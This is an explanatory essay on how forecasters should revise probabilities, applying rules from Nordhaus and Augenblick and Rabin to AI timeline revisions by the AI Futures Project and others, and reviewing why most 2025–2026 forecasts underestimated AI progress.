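When an indicator gives a new reading, a forecaster has to decide how much to change her forecast. Nobody can be certain that she changed it by the right amount until the outcome is known, but good revisions follow a few rules, and outsiders can check much sooner whether she followed some of them.

### Why revisions should be hard to predict

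A forecaster should not be able to predict her next revision. If she gives TED-AI a 40% chance today of arriving before 2028 and expects to say 50% next month, she has a reason to say 50% now.

A forecaster's forecast today should equal the average of the forecasts she might give next month, weighted by how likely she is to give each one. If she is at 80%, she might have a four-in-five chance of rising to 84% and a one-in-five chance of falling to 64%. The average is still 80%, so she is following this rule even though she will probably revise her forecast upwards.

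*Forecasting Efficiency* (Nordhaus, 1987) turned this idea into a test. If forecasters use everything they know, their last revision should not help predict the next one. Nordhaus tested forecasts of the economy, energy use and oil prices, and in 50 of 51 tests the revisions were positively correlated, so one upward revision tended to follow another. Nordhaus and Durlauf (1984) had already examined about 1,200 revisions from 1978 to 1982 and found that forecasters absorbed news slowly. The pattern is consistent with forecasters disliking large, sudden changes.

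AI forecasters may have the same habit. The AI Futures Project has published a history of its members' median dates for artificial general intelligence, which it now defines as TED-AI. Lifland's median was 2060 in 2021, then moved to 2050, 2038, 2035, 2032 and, in April 2025, 2031. If each revision had been equally likely to go either way, the chance of all five going the same way would have been one in 16.

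### Why a median date can drift while nothing happens

The rule applies to probabilities, but median dates can move in a predictable direction even when the forecaster has made no mistake. The invented forecast used earlier to compare the median with the mode gave a milestone a 10% chance of arriving in 2027. If that year passes without the milestone and the forecaster learns nothing else, she removes the 10% and scales up the remaining probabilities to total 100%.

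| Milestone arrives by the end of | Forecast at the start of 2027 | Forecast at the start of 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 10% | 0% |
| 2028 | 28% | 20% |
| 2029 | 41% | 34% |
| 2030 | 51% | 46% |
| 2031 | 56% | 51% |

Her median moves from November 2030 to about October 2031. At the start of 2027 she could have given this shift a 90% chance, yet both forecasts are sound. The probability of arrival by the end of 2030 still follows the rule. It had a 10% chance of rising to 100% and a 90% chance of falling to 46%, which averages to the original 51%.

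Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, give the example of a politician who will win an election unless he makes a gaffe first. Each quiet day makes his victory a little more likely, so a sensible forecast rises slightly on most days and drops to zero if he makes a gaffe.

Signs of progress have the opposite effect on an AI date. If early milestones arrive on schedule, very late dates become less likely and the median moves earlier. Many AI forecasts have a long tail of late dates, so repeated moves to an earlier median are weaker evidence of slow updating than Nordhaus's results for oil prices are. This may partly explain Lifland's five revisions, but he also wrote in July 2022 that he had badly underestimated progress on two AI benchmarks.

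The passage of time can't explain every shift to a later date either. Between April 2025 and January 2026, Kokotajlo's median for TED-AI moved from 2028 to December 2030. He presumably gave it very little chance of arriving within those nine months, so he learned almost nothing from its absence.

### How much movement is too much?

Augenblick and Rabin found a way to check whether someone changes her mind too much. They measure movement by squaring each change in a probability and adding up the squares. They measure uncertainty by *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.25 at a probability of 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. For a rational forecaster,

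expected movement = expected reduction in uncertainty

In other words, someone who keeps changing her mind should, on average, be getting closer to certainty.

For example, before two coin tosses, the chance of two heads is 25%, so the uncertainty is 0.25 × 0.75, or 0.1875. If the first coin lands tails, the forecast drops to zero and the movement is 0.25², or 0.0625. If it lands heads, the forecast rises to 50%, then moves to 0% or 100% after the second toss, so the movement is 0.25² + 0.5², or 0.3125. The two cases are equally likely, so the average movement is 0.1875, the same as the initial uncertainty.

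The proof is short. For one revision from *p* to *q*,

movement − reduction = (2*p* − 1)(*p* − *q*)

A rational forecaster's next forecast, *q*, equals the current one, *p*, on average, so the right-hand side of the equation averages zero. The right-hand side is positive when a forecast moves back towards 50%, so people who repeatedly lose their confidence show too much movement.

Consider a forecaster who says 50%, then 60%, 45% and 70%.

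| Revision | Movement | Reduction in uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| 50% to 60% | 0.0100 | 0.0100 |
| 60% to 45% | 0.0225 | −0.0075 |
| 45% to 70% | 0.0625 | 0.0375 |
| Total | 0.0950 | 0.0400 |

She moved more than twice as much as her gain in certainty would justify, but one path can't prove that she was irrational, because the news may have been contradictory. For a forecast that starts at 50% and runs until the outcome is known, Augenblick and Rabin prove that a rational person's movement has less than a 5% chance of exceeding 2.69. Their calculations suggest that the true 5% cutoff is about 1.31. She would have to swing between 45% and 70% about 21 times to reach even that lower figure. For many forecasts combined, they recommend using their main test only if the total movement is at least 3, which would take about 32 paths like hers.

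They applied it to more than 3,000 people who forecast nearly 300 geopolitical events. On average, these people's forecasts moved 20% more than they should have. Prices on a large sports betting market moved by about the right amount, once the researchers removed rapid changes that looked like trading noise.

Nordhaus found that forecasters change their forecasts too slowly, while Augenblick and Rabin found that they change them too quickly. Both can be right if people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) reports this pattern in an experiment and in betting and financial markets. A forecaster with this habit who tracks AI progress would change their forecast too much after each new benchmark record and too little after rare, important news.

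The result about movement also gives a rough idea of how much a forecast should change in a month. Suppose the forecast is 50% and the outcome will be known in a year. The total expected movement is 0.25, or about 0.021 a month if information arrives evenly. The square root of the monthly figure gives a typical change of 14 percentage points. The table shows the same calculation for other cases.

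| Current forecast | Typical monthly change if the outcome is a year away | If it is five years away |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 14 points | 6 points |
| 20% | 12 points | 5 points |
| 5% | 6 points | 3 points |

Information rarely arrives evenly, so a forecast should change a little in most months and much more in a few. Still, a forecaster who starts 2027 with a 50% chance of TED-AI before 2028 should expect her forecast to change a lot during the year, and if it doesn't, she may be ignoring the news.

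None of this works for forecasts of dates. Augenblick and Rabin show that a rational person could produce any sequence of expected values, because dates and prices have no fixed range, whereas probabilities must fall between 0% and 100%. To test someone who forecasts AI progress, outsiders would need many successive estimates from that person of the probability that the same event will happen by the same deadline.

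### Small, frequent steps

A forecaster can pass these tests and still be inaccurate. In *Small steps to accuracy*, Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2020) studied which updating habits go with accuracy, using data from a forecasting tournament that ran from 2011 to 2015. Their main sample was 515 people who had revised their forecasts on at least ten questions. The 481 questions were mostly about world politics, and half closed within about three months.

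The researchers randomly split each person's questions into two halves. They measured updating habits on one half and accuracy on the other, so that luck on a particular question couldn't create a link between the two. They repeated the split 50 times.

People who made frequent, small revisions were the most accurate. The table shows the Brier scores that the researchers' statistical model predicts for an untrained forecaster who is average in every other way. This version of the score runs from 0 to 2, and lower is better.

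| Habit | Low | Average | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasts per question | 1.1 (score 0.39) | 1.7 (score 0.36) | 2.8 (score 0.33) |
| Average size of a revision | 10 points (score 0.33) | 20 points (score 0.36) | 31 points (score 0.39) |

Superforecasters made about five forecasts per question and changed them by 11 points on average. People who often re-entered the same forecast tended to be slightly less accurate.

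People who made small revisions did well mainly because their first forecasts were good and needed less correction, so their success doesn't show that everyone should make smaller revisions. Frequent updaters started no better than anyone else but improved as the deadline approached. Atanasov and colleagues also recalculated the final forecasts as if every revision had been larger or smaller. Revisions 20–30% larger would have improved scores by only 0.3%, so on average people were already revising by about the right amount.

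In an experiment the researchers describe in Scientific American, they gave an hour of training to about half the participants, chosen at random. The trained participants then revised their forecasts more often and by smaller amounts, and their forecasts were more accurate. The training aimed to improve accuracy in general and covered base rates, combining sources and responding to new information.

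The tournament's main lesson for AI is that forecasters who review the evidence every month will usually need only small changes, while those who wait a year may need a large one. But its questions were short-term and mostly about familiar kinds of events, and a big surprise in AI would call for a larger revision.

### How the AI Futures Project changed its dates

The AI Futures Project has explained its revisions in unusual detail. Its dates are easy to misread because it has emphasised different milestones at different times, so the table compares only dates for the same milestone.

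| Period | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 to January 2026 | TED-AI | 2028 to December 2030 | 2031 to January 2035 |
| December 2025 to April 2026 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 to mid-2028 | 2032 to mid-2030 |
| April to August 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 to November 2027 | Mid-2030 to January 2030 |
| August to November 2026 | SAR | About the end of 2028 to 2027 | After 2028 to 2027 |

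Even in April 2025, most of the *AI 2027* team expected slower progress than the scenario describes. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Scott Alexander suggested reading the story as roughly an 80th-percentile fast scenario. He admitted that the team had kept the year 2027 partly because it would have been annoying to change.

The group moved its dates later partly because of events and partly because of its own modelling. Lifland moved to 2033 in July 2025 after correcting the old model and seeing evidence that AI tools had slowed some programmers down. He moved to 2035 in November because of early results from the new AI Futures Model. That month, Kokotajlo said things were going somewhat slower than in the story. Finding a mistake in a model is a good reason to revise a forecast, but it isn't evidence about whether AI progress has slowed.

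By April 2026 the forecasts were moving back toward earlier dates. The AI Futures Project explained that coding agents had improved faster than it expected over the previous three to five months. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the time horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him, Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of the 80% time horizon an Automated Coder would need, from three years to one. At a steady doubling time of four months, that last change alone moves the forecast about six months earlier.

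METR's chart supplied the forecast's starting point, its growth rate and some of the evidence that Opus 4.6 was impressive. The group also pointed to the revenue of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, which had passed an annual rate of $2.5 billion within nine months of release. The group's medians for TED-AI moved about 1.5 years earlier, which undid more than half of the delay Kokotajlo had added in 2025.

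The group described the August change as small. Some of it may not reflect new evidence, because the group had started to forecast what would happen if AI developed as fast as technically feasible. A forecaster who had previously allowed for political delays would get an earlier date just by leaving them out.

Kokotajlo also described a simple way to revise a forecast in the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. The forecaster writes a detailed scenario, waits, estimates how fast events are moving compared with the scenario, and then stretches or shrinks the rest of its timeline to match. At 75% of the pace of *AI 2027*, the Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027, and at 60% it would arrive in early 2028. As a result, he moved his forecast one month earlier.

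He also became slightly more confident in August, because three ways of estimating the date had given similar answers. The group acknowledged that its members might have unconsciously chosen inputs that confirmed their existing views. They had tried not to look at the results while choosing inputs, although Lifland had already seen results from a simplified model. Forecasters who choose inputs that confirm their views will tend to revise too little, much like the ones Nordhaus studied.

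### A result the model had almost ruled out

In November, METR's assessment of Anthropic implied a 1.7x speed-up from AI. Even the most aggressive version of the model, Kokotajlo's, had given that result less than a 4% chance. Lifland and colleagues published their response within days and warned that it might contain errors.

They kept only the model's simulations that matched the new figure and looked at when SAR arrived in them. This applies Bayes' rule by simulation, and it changes the forecaster's beliefs about every parameter, including those nobody has measured. In most of the remaining simulations, AI already had good research taste in September 2026, typically about as good as a median human researcher's. This is one reason the filtered model gives such an early date for SAR.

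Early results from P-Zero Research gave that some independent support. Brendan Halstead, one of the group's forecasters, had noted in August that the results showed Anthropic's Opus 5 matching human experts on tests of research taste. But those tests used tasks with verifiable answers, and such tasks are probably easier for AI than most research decisions.

Filtering on a single number also ignores the uncertainty in that number. METR would not have been surprised if Anthropic's overall pace were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the old rate. If AI caused 80% of the increase, AI alone would have raised the pace to between about 1.2 and 2.6 times the old rate.

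| True speed-up from AI | Probability before the assessment | Chance that METR would report about 1.7 | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 70% | 10% | 34% |
| 1.4 | 26% | 40% | 50% |
| 1.7 | 4% | 80% | 16% |

A strict filter would put 100% on the bottom row. Someone who trusted the original model and allowed for measurement error would instead conclude that METR's figure was probably too high.

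But such a large surprise should also reduce trust in the model. Suppose a forecaster is 90% sure that the model is sound, and that it gave METR's result a 4% chance. Some unknown better model would have given it a 30% chance. After seeing the result, she should be only about 55% sure that the original model is sound:

(0.9 × 4%) ÷ (0.9 × 4% + 0.1 × 30%) = 55%

She then has to choose between changing the parameters and changing the model. If she raises the estimate of AI's current research taste, the equations stay the same and still predict rapid acceleration. If she adds a one-off gain from better training methods, the new model might fit November's result just as well but predict much less acceleration afterwards. Lifland and colleagues considered both kinds of change and reached no strong conclusion.

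Half of the filtered runs reach SAR by February 2027, so their speed-up should soon be far above 1.7. If a second measurement in the spring of 2027 still gave 1.7, that would be strong evidence against those runs.

The group didn't adopt the filtered model's date as its forecast. It compared several methods:

| Method | SAR date |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, filtered to match 1.7 | February 2027 |
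| Extrapolating research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extrapolating the gain in research speed per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Extrapolating how much of its research Anthropic has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extrapolating the labour uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |

The last two methods may underestimate the pace of progress because they don't allow for automation speeding it up further, although staff may also exaggerate their uplift. All the members concluded that, without a substantial deliberate slowdown, SAR would probably arrive in 2027. The methods are less independent than they look because most of them use data from Anthropic.

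### Other revisions in 2026

A single group's revisions may reflect its own habits, so it helps to look at a large panel. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute repeated a question in its LEAP survey for the first time, nine months after originally asking it.

The question was about AI's impact on society by 2040, measured on a scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, level 8 is one of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 is one of the millennium, such as agriculture. Level 10 is comparable to the rise of humans.

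The Forecasting Research Institute compared the answers of 264 experts and superforecasters who took both surveys. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, which roughly halved the gap between the two groups. The public's average rose by only 0.07.

Some individual answers changed by much more than these small averages. About 15% of participants moved up by more than one level, and 11% moved down by more than one. If everyone had responded to the same news in the same way, fewer people should have moved down. Some probably interpreted events differently, and others may have answered a vague question differently the second time. A change in one person's answer is therefore weak evidence about AI compared with a shift in a large group's average.

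Another question in the survey shows how quickly a forecast can go out of date. When the survey opened on 20 April, the longest 80% time horizon was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Anthropic's Mythos model. Anyone who had answered in April had good reason to revise their forecast within three weeks, but people can't update their answers to a one-off question.

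Ajeya Cotra revised one of her forecasts almost as quickly. On 14 January 2026, she predicted that the longest 50% time horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with a 20% chance that it would exceed about 40 hours. In February, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours. Cotra raised her prediction to more than 100 hours in Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026).

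She didn't take the 12 hours literally, because the estimate was so uncertain. She gave more weight to results on individual tasks. METR had 19 software tasks that it estimated would take people more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of them at least once. AI agents had also completed some very well-specified projects, such as writing a web browser, that would take people weeks or months.

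Cotra also had a reason to expect the time horizon to grow faster. People can usually divide a month-long project into smaller parts, which is hard to do with an hour of debugging. If AI agents could reliably do two-week tasks, a team of them might handle much longer projects. She doubted that this would work completely, but the possibility made it harder to rule out a very long time horizon.

Going from 12 hours to 100 in ten months would take one doubling every 3.3 months, about twice as fast as the old trend of one every seven months. So Cotra had raised both the starting point and the growth rate. The rule allows some revisions this large. If she raised her probability of more than 40 hours from 20% to, say, 80%, a rational forecaster starting at 20% could expect a rise like that up to one time in four.

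A forecaster can respond to good evidence without changing every forecast, and she left one of hers unchanged. In January she had given a 10% chance that AI would fully automate AI research by the end of 2026. Other forecasters then told her that this seemed high, but after the February results she thought 10% was about right again. Full automation would also require research judgement and creativity, and the new evidence was mostly about software.

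### Did forecasters overreact in November, or react too late?

METR's assessment led many people to revise their forecasts. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) worries that some of them went too far and now expect superintelligence in 2027. He puts the chance of SAR in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He also thinks many of the revisions should have come months earlier, because Anthropic and OpenAI had already described how fast they were moving.

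The size of the revisions doesn't by itself show an overreaction. Suppose that in August 2026 a forecaster gave SAR a 30% chance of arriving by the end of 2027, and in November raised it to 60%. If information arrives evenly, a typical three-month change on that question would be about 20 points, so a change of 30 points is large but not extraordinary.

Whether she was right to move from 30% to 60% depends on how likely something other than rapid automation was to produce METR's result. Suppose she thought the result had a 70% chance of appearing if SAR was coming by the end of 2027 and a 20% chance otherwise. Her move would then be exactly right. If the second figure were 30%, she should have moved only to 50%. A modest disagreement about one-off gains or misleading benchmark scores could therefore explain most of the gap between Mowshowitz and the AI Futures Project.

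Anthropic's redactions matter for the same reason. The hidden evidence might have ruled out some of the other explanations or made them look more likely. Readers have to rely on METR's judgement, so they should change their forecasts less than if they could check the evidence themselves.

To judge whether forecasters reacted too late, it helps to ask what they expected METR to find. Suppose the same forecaster would go to 60% if METR found a large speed-up caused by AI, and to 20% if it didn't. Her forecast beforehand should have been the weighted average of the two:

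| Chance she gave METR of finding a large speed-up | Forecast she should have held beforehand |
|---|---|
| 25% | 30% |
| 50% | 40% |
| 70% | 48% |

A forecast of 30% made sense only if she thought such a finding was unlikely. That view was reasonable in early 2026 but harder to defend after Amodei's September essay described the acceleration.

Forecasters had good reason to discount what companies said, since talk of rapid progress can attract investors. METR's staff had inside access and took no payment, so their assessment gave forecasters new evidence. But even a discounted claim deserves some weight, and the AI Futures Project had already revised its forecasts to earlier dates in both April and August. Forecasters who react slowly would make three such revisions in a row, although three are too few to prove that this happened.

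On balance, the criticism that forecasters reacted too late is better supported than the criticism that they overreacted. The second applies mainly to people who treat 2027 as settled or take the filtered model's February date at face value. The AI Futures Project did neither, and its 35–65% range for TED-AI before 2028 leaves a substantial chance of a later date.

A forecaster can guard against both mistakes by writing down, before the next assessment of an AI company, the forecast she would make after each possible result. If the average of those forecasts, weighted by how likely she thinks each result is, differs from her current forecast, she should change the current forecast now or reconsider how strongly she would react to the results.

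## Why have most forecasts been too low, and where were they too high?

In the forecasts from 2025 and 2026 that can now be checked, most forecasters underestimated what AI would be able to do and how much money it would earn. Their forecasts were more accurate for the wider economy, where AI has had little visible effect so far. Some expected a stronger public reaction than occurred.

### Forecasts and outcomes

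The broadest comparison is Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), which checks 18 months of forecasts, including his own as a member of the LEAP panel. Revenue in the table is annualised, usually by multiplying a recent month's revenue by 12.

| Subject | Forecaster | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | Todd | 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
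| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd | 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| 80% time horizon | Most forecasters | 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters | 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters | $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
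| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | AI researchers | About 2054 | September 2026 |

Todd's forecasts for the two tests were higher than most people's, so the typical forecaster missed by more than he did.

The largest forecasting error was in mathematics. In December 2024, more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences estimated when AI would solve an open problem comparable to a Millennium Prize Problem. Their median date was about 28 years too late. By October 2026, AI had also solved hundreds of other important open problems. Todd had given a Millennium-level result only a 7% chance by the end of 2027, partly because he expected AI to find unsolved problems much harder than difficult problems with known answers. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, was one of the few who predicted such a result, though the AI critic Gary Marcus called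 his prediction "pure fantasy".

Only one forecast in the table, the one about work tasks, had reached its deadline when Todd wrote. The others are included because events had already overtaken them. A forecast that is too high can't be proved wrong until its deadline, so although the misses in the table are real, the table can't show how many forecasts were too high. Todd thinks one of his own, $225 billion in revenue for the leading AI companies by the end of 2026, may turn out to be too high.

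### Forecasts for 2025

Epoch AI reviewed forecasts that avoid this problem, because every deadline had passed. In a survey by the AI Digest, a website about AI progress, 421 people forecast how AI would perform on five benchmarks at the end of 2025. Their forecasts were close on two benchmarks, too low on two and too high on one.

| Benchmark | Score when the survey began | Median forecast | Outcome |
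|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath | 2.0% | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competition tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software problems) | 55.0% | 88% | 80.9% |

These forecasters were not typical, since half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. That half forecast no more accurately than the rest, and if anything slightly less accurately. Someone can expect human-level AI to arrive late because they doubt that benchmarks measure the right things, and still forecast benchmark results well.

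Forecasters overestimated progress on SWE-bench Verified because they reasoned that its coding problems suited reasoning models, that companies trained for it, and that scores usually rise quickly once a benchmark is half solved. Epoch AI thinks these arguments were broadly right and isn't sure why the score stopped near 81%. Part of the reason may be that all the models it had tested had together solved 87% of the problems, so a single model would have had to do better than all of them combined to reach 88%.

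Forecasters underestimated Cybench scores the most. Some failed to extrapolate the existing trend. Others expected companies to withhold high scores, which could attract scrutiny by suggesting that a model could carry out cyberattacks. However, this social pressure did not hold down the published scores.

The survey also covered the risk levels that OpenAI assigns to its models. The median forecaster gave a 60% chance that the cybersecurity level would rise, 65% for the level covering AI that acts on its own, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. All three levels rose. The average Brier score for these forecasts is 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% each time. Most of the error came from the weapons question, where many forecasters doubted that AI could meaningfully help people without expert training.

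### How *AI 2027* scored

Most of the early predictions in *AI 2027* were too high. Lifland and Kokotajlo graded them by calculating a pace for each measurable prediction, where 100% means that events moved as fast as the scenario predicted and 50% means half as fast.

The story predicted that AI would score 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a software benchmark, by the middle of 2025, but the best real score was well short of that, at 74.5%. OpenAI reached a valuation of $500 billion in October 2025, four months later than the leading company did in the story. But its annualised revenue reached about $20 billion by the end of the year, slightly ahead of the predicted $18 billion. Todd reports that revenue was even further ahead by September 2026, with Anthropic earning around $65 billion a year, compared with $38 billion for the story's leading company.

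The story's general description of 2025 was more accurate than many of its numbers. It described AI agents that could book and buy things but were not widely used, and coding agents that were beginning to change programmers' work. It was less accurate about competition, placing the fictional OpenBrain three to nine months ahead of its rivals. The real lead among American companies was about two months at most, according to a passage quoted in the comments on the AI Futures Project blog.

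The overall grade depends heavily on how the graders combine the results. Averaging by category gave a pace of 58% to 66%, which they summarised as roughly 65%. Averaging the individual predictions gave 75%, and their median was 84%. Lifland and Kokotajlo preferred the 65% figure. In August 2026, with more data, the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* put the pace at about 70–90%. At that pace, events would be two to five months behind the scenario 16 months after its publication.

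One grade is complicated by an error in the group's published graph, which showed a faster curve than its April 2025 model produced in a central run. The 80% time horizon grew at 104% of the pace in that run, but at only 66% of the pace in the graph. Because readers in 2025 saw the graph, 66% is the fairer grade for what the group told the public, though 104% is fairer for what its model implied.

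The worst grade, 17% of the predicted pace, was for the uplift that AI gives to AI research. In comments on the blog Second Thoughts, Kokotajlo and Lifland explained that this figure is misleading because they had set the starting point too high. Suppose a forecaster thinks AI makes researchers 10% faster and expects 16% a year later. If the true figure was 5% and it rises to 11%, it has increased by six percentage points, as she predicted. Measured from her mistaken starting point, though, it has risen by only one point, or 17% of the predicted increase.

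The prediction that received the worst grade in February was five months ahead of schedule by November, according to an estimate that Lifland and colleagues drew from METR's assessment of Anthropic. Part of that change was probably real acceleration, but researchers measure uplift so poorly that a new estimate can change the earlier grade.

*AI 2027* looks much too fast by another standard. Naam found that the 80% time horizons in the original scenario were 111 times OpenAI's results on real research tasks and 114 times Google's. Even if some of those tasks were impossible, the gap suggests that a scenario that is nearly right about benchmarks can still be far off about real research work.

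### Who came closest?

Todd found that superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts did better but still forecast too little, while company leaders were usually a little too optimistic. He suggests that when a leader says something will happen in six months, people should expect it in six to 18 months.

The leader's predictions are less accurate than that rule makes them sound, since an event that takes 18 months has taken three times as long as the leader said. If the same ratio held over longer periods, a prediction about the next two years could take six years to come true. Nobody has tested the rule over periods that long.

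Some well-known predictions failed. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) lists five settled predictions. Only one came true, the prediction that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Three others were too early. Amodei expected AI to be writing 90% of code by 2025, Altman expected AI agents to join the workforce that year, and Musk expected AI to be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The site selects the most prominent predictions, so its 20% success rate probably isn't typical.

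A failed prediction can still be closer to the truth than the consensus. *2025 in AI predictions* records that Aidan McLau gave a 60% chance that a model in OpenAI's o-series would solve a Millennium Prize Problem in 2025. None did, but AI solved one about nine months after the deadline.

The superforecasters' poor result may be particular to AI. They qualify in tournaments that, according to Murphy and colleagues, deal mainly with world politics. A different contest, begun in 2022, covered climate change, nuclear war and pandemics as well as AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall on the 38 questions resolved by mid-2025.

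Forecasters have underestimated AI before, but not always. An analysis published by Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder, also found that participants in an earlier tournament with cash prizes on the forecasting site Metaculus had underestimated progress on benchmarks. But Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* revisited a 2016 survey in which 352 AI scientists predicted dates for 32 milestones, and judged that, six years on, the scientists had got the overall pace "just right".

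### Where caution was right

Most forecasters expected AI to have little effect on growth and employment by now, and Todd agrees that the effect hasn't been large. In March 2025 he expected the economy to "continue pretty much as normal for a while".

This is compatible with revenue that beat nearly every forecast, because the $100 billion a year that OpenAI and Anthropic were earning in July 2026 is less than 0.1% of the world economy. Similarly, if AI is used for 5.7% of tasks and saves a quarter of the time on them, it saves about 1.4% of all working time. Spread over the three years after ChatGPT's launch, that is less than half a percentage point a year, which would be hard to notice among the other things that affect growth.

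People disagree about why the effects are still small. Second Thoughts argues that companies would be earning far more from AI if it were as capable as its benchmark scores suggest. It attributes the gap to AI's uneven abilities and to businesses' struggle to fit AI into their work. Lifland replied that revenue growth deserves much more weight than stories about these difficulties. Both could be right, because AI use can grow very fast and still be small compared with what the technology could do.

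Forecasters deserve only modest credit for this success. Growth and employment rarely change dramatically within 18 months, so a forecast of no large change was likely to be right whatever happened in AI. Its accuracy provides little support for similar forecasts about the 2030s.

### Expecting the old trend to return

Todd attributes his errors mainly to not knowing whether the 2024 speed-up in AI progress would last. His forecasts often fell halfway between the old trend and the faster new one, and progress stayed on the faster one.

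Cotra reached her January 2026 forecast of a 24-hour time horizon in a similar way. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours, and she forecast a little more because recent growth might have been faster. The calculation below starts from a five-hour horizon in November 2025 and uses both the old doubling time and the four-month one that Kokotajlo adopted in the spring, as the AI Futures Project reported.

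| Doubling time | Time horizon at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|
| 7 months | 18 hours |
| 4 months | 48 hours |

Cotra's median was much closer to the slower trend, and she soon had to raise it.

Choosing a figure between two trends can be reasonable. If a forecaster thinks each trend has a 50% chance of continuing, her median should fall between them, and it will be too low whenever the faster trend continues. But it would be a mistake to keep choosing a figure in between as evidence for the faster trend builds up. Todd says he had corrected this mistake by the end of 2025 and that his later forecasts were more accurate.

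### Misreading percentages

Todd also thinks he misread test scores. A rise from 2% to 4% doubles the score, just as a rise from 10% to 20% does, though it looks trivial by comparison. If progress multiplies scores at a steady rate, the two rises take equally long.

A score can't double once it passes 50%, so steady progress is easier to describe in odds, the number of right answers for each wrong one. Suppose a model scores 2% and its odds triple every year. Its scores over the next five years would be 6%, 16%, 36%, 62% and 83%. The odds grow at the same rate throughout, but the score rises four points in the first year and 27 in the fourth. A forecast that extended the early gains in a straight line would be far too low.

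FrontierMath offers a rough test of this explanation. The best score was 40.7% at the end of 2025, and a forecaster could have extended the past year's progress by nine months in two ways. The result also depends on the starting score, because OpenAI's o3 model raised the best score from 2% to 24% around the time the 2025 survey began.

| Score at the start of 2025 | Forecast for September 2026, straight line | Forecast for September 2026, steady growth in odds |
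|---|---|---|
| 2%, without o3 | 70% | 91% |
| 24%, with o3 | 53% | 55% |

The actual score was 94%. Thinking in odds nearly removes the error if o3 is excluded, but hardly helps if o3 is included, in which case progress must have accelerated in 2026. The second row is probably the fairer test, because OpenAI had already announced o3. So misreading percentages explains some of the underestimates, but not all of this one.

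### Base rates and compound growth

Good forecasters usually start from a base rate, which is how often something similar has happened in the past. This works well for elections and wars but can go badly wrong for anything that grows by a large multiple each year, because a small error in the multiple has a large effect and old figures quickly become useless.

Forecasters in the AI Digest survey expected OpenAI, Anthropic and Musk's company xAI to reach a combined $16 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2025. The actual figure was $30.4 billion, 1.9 times as much. The survey had given forecasters an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, which relied on OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. By December 2024 the correct figure was about $6.4 billion.

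The median forecast amounts to 3.4-fold growth from the figure the forecasters saw. The same growth from $6.4 billion would have produced about $22 billion. In proportional terms, about half of the error came from a starting figure that was a few months old. The other half came from underestimating growth, since revenue grew about 4.8-fold. Many of the forecasters who explained their reasoning had assumed that revenue would double or triple, a very high rate for almost any other industry.

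Mathematicians had solved one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems in the 26 years since the prizes began, which suggests a base rate of about 4% a year. That rate reflected only human work, so it was of little use once AI could do mathematics too.

### AI forecasters made the same mistake

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute concluded that AI had probably caught up with superforecasters, based on ForecastBench, a forecasting test it runs. Stadie, Kang and colleagues (2025) had already reported the same result for their own system.

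Good Judgment, the company that selects superforecasters, objects in *Not So Fast* that the human scores date from July 2024, when superforecasters worked largely alone and seldom updated their forecasts. The company has an interest in the answer, but the objection is reasonable.

But a contest against current human forecasters gave a similar result. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points per question, a difference that could easily be chance. The gap had been 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. People still took the top four individual places. De Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, had written a year earlier that AI couldn't compete with the best human forecasters. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), he considers the competition close.

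AI's forecasting ability improved slightly faster than projected. Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* extended past improvement in a straight line and projected that AI would match superforecasters in late 2026, with a 95% confidence interval from December 2025 to January 2028. The institute announced in July that AI had done so, a few months before the central date but well inside the interval.

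Despite this skill, AI forecasters underestimated AI. Alexander reports that in the summer of 2026, both the best people and the best AI systems gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem that year. That forecast has a Brier score of 0.90, close to the worst possible.

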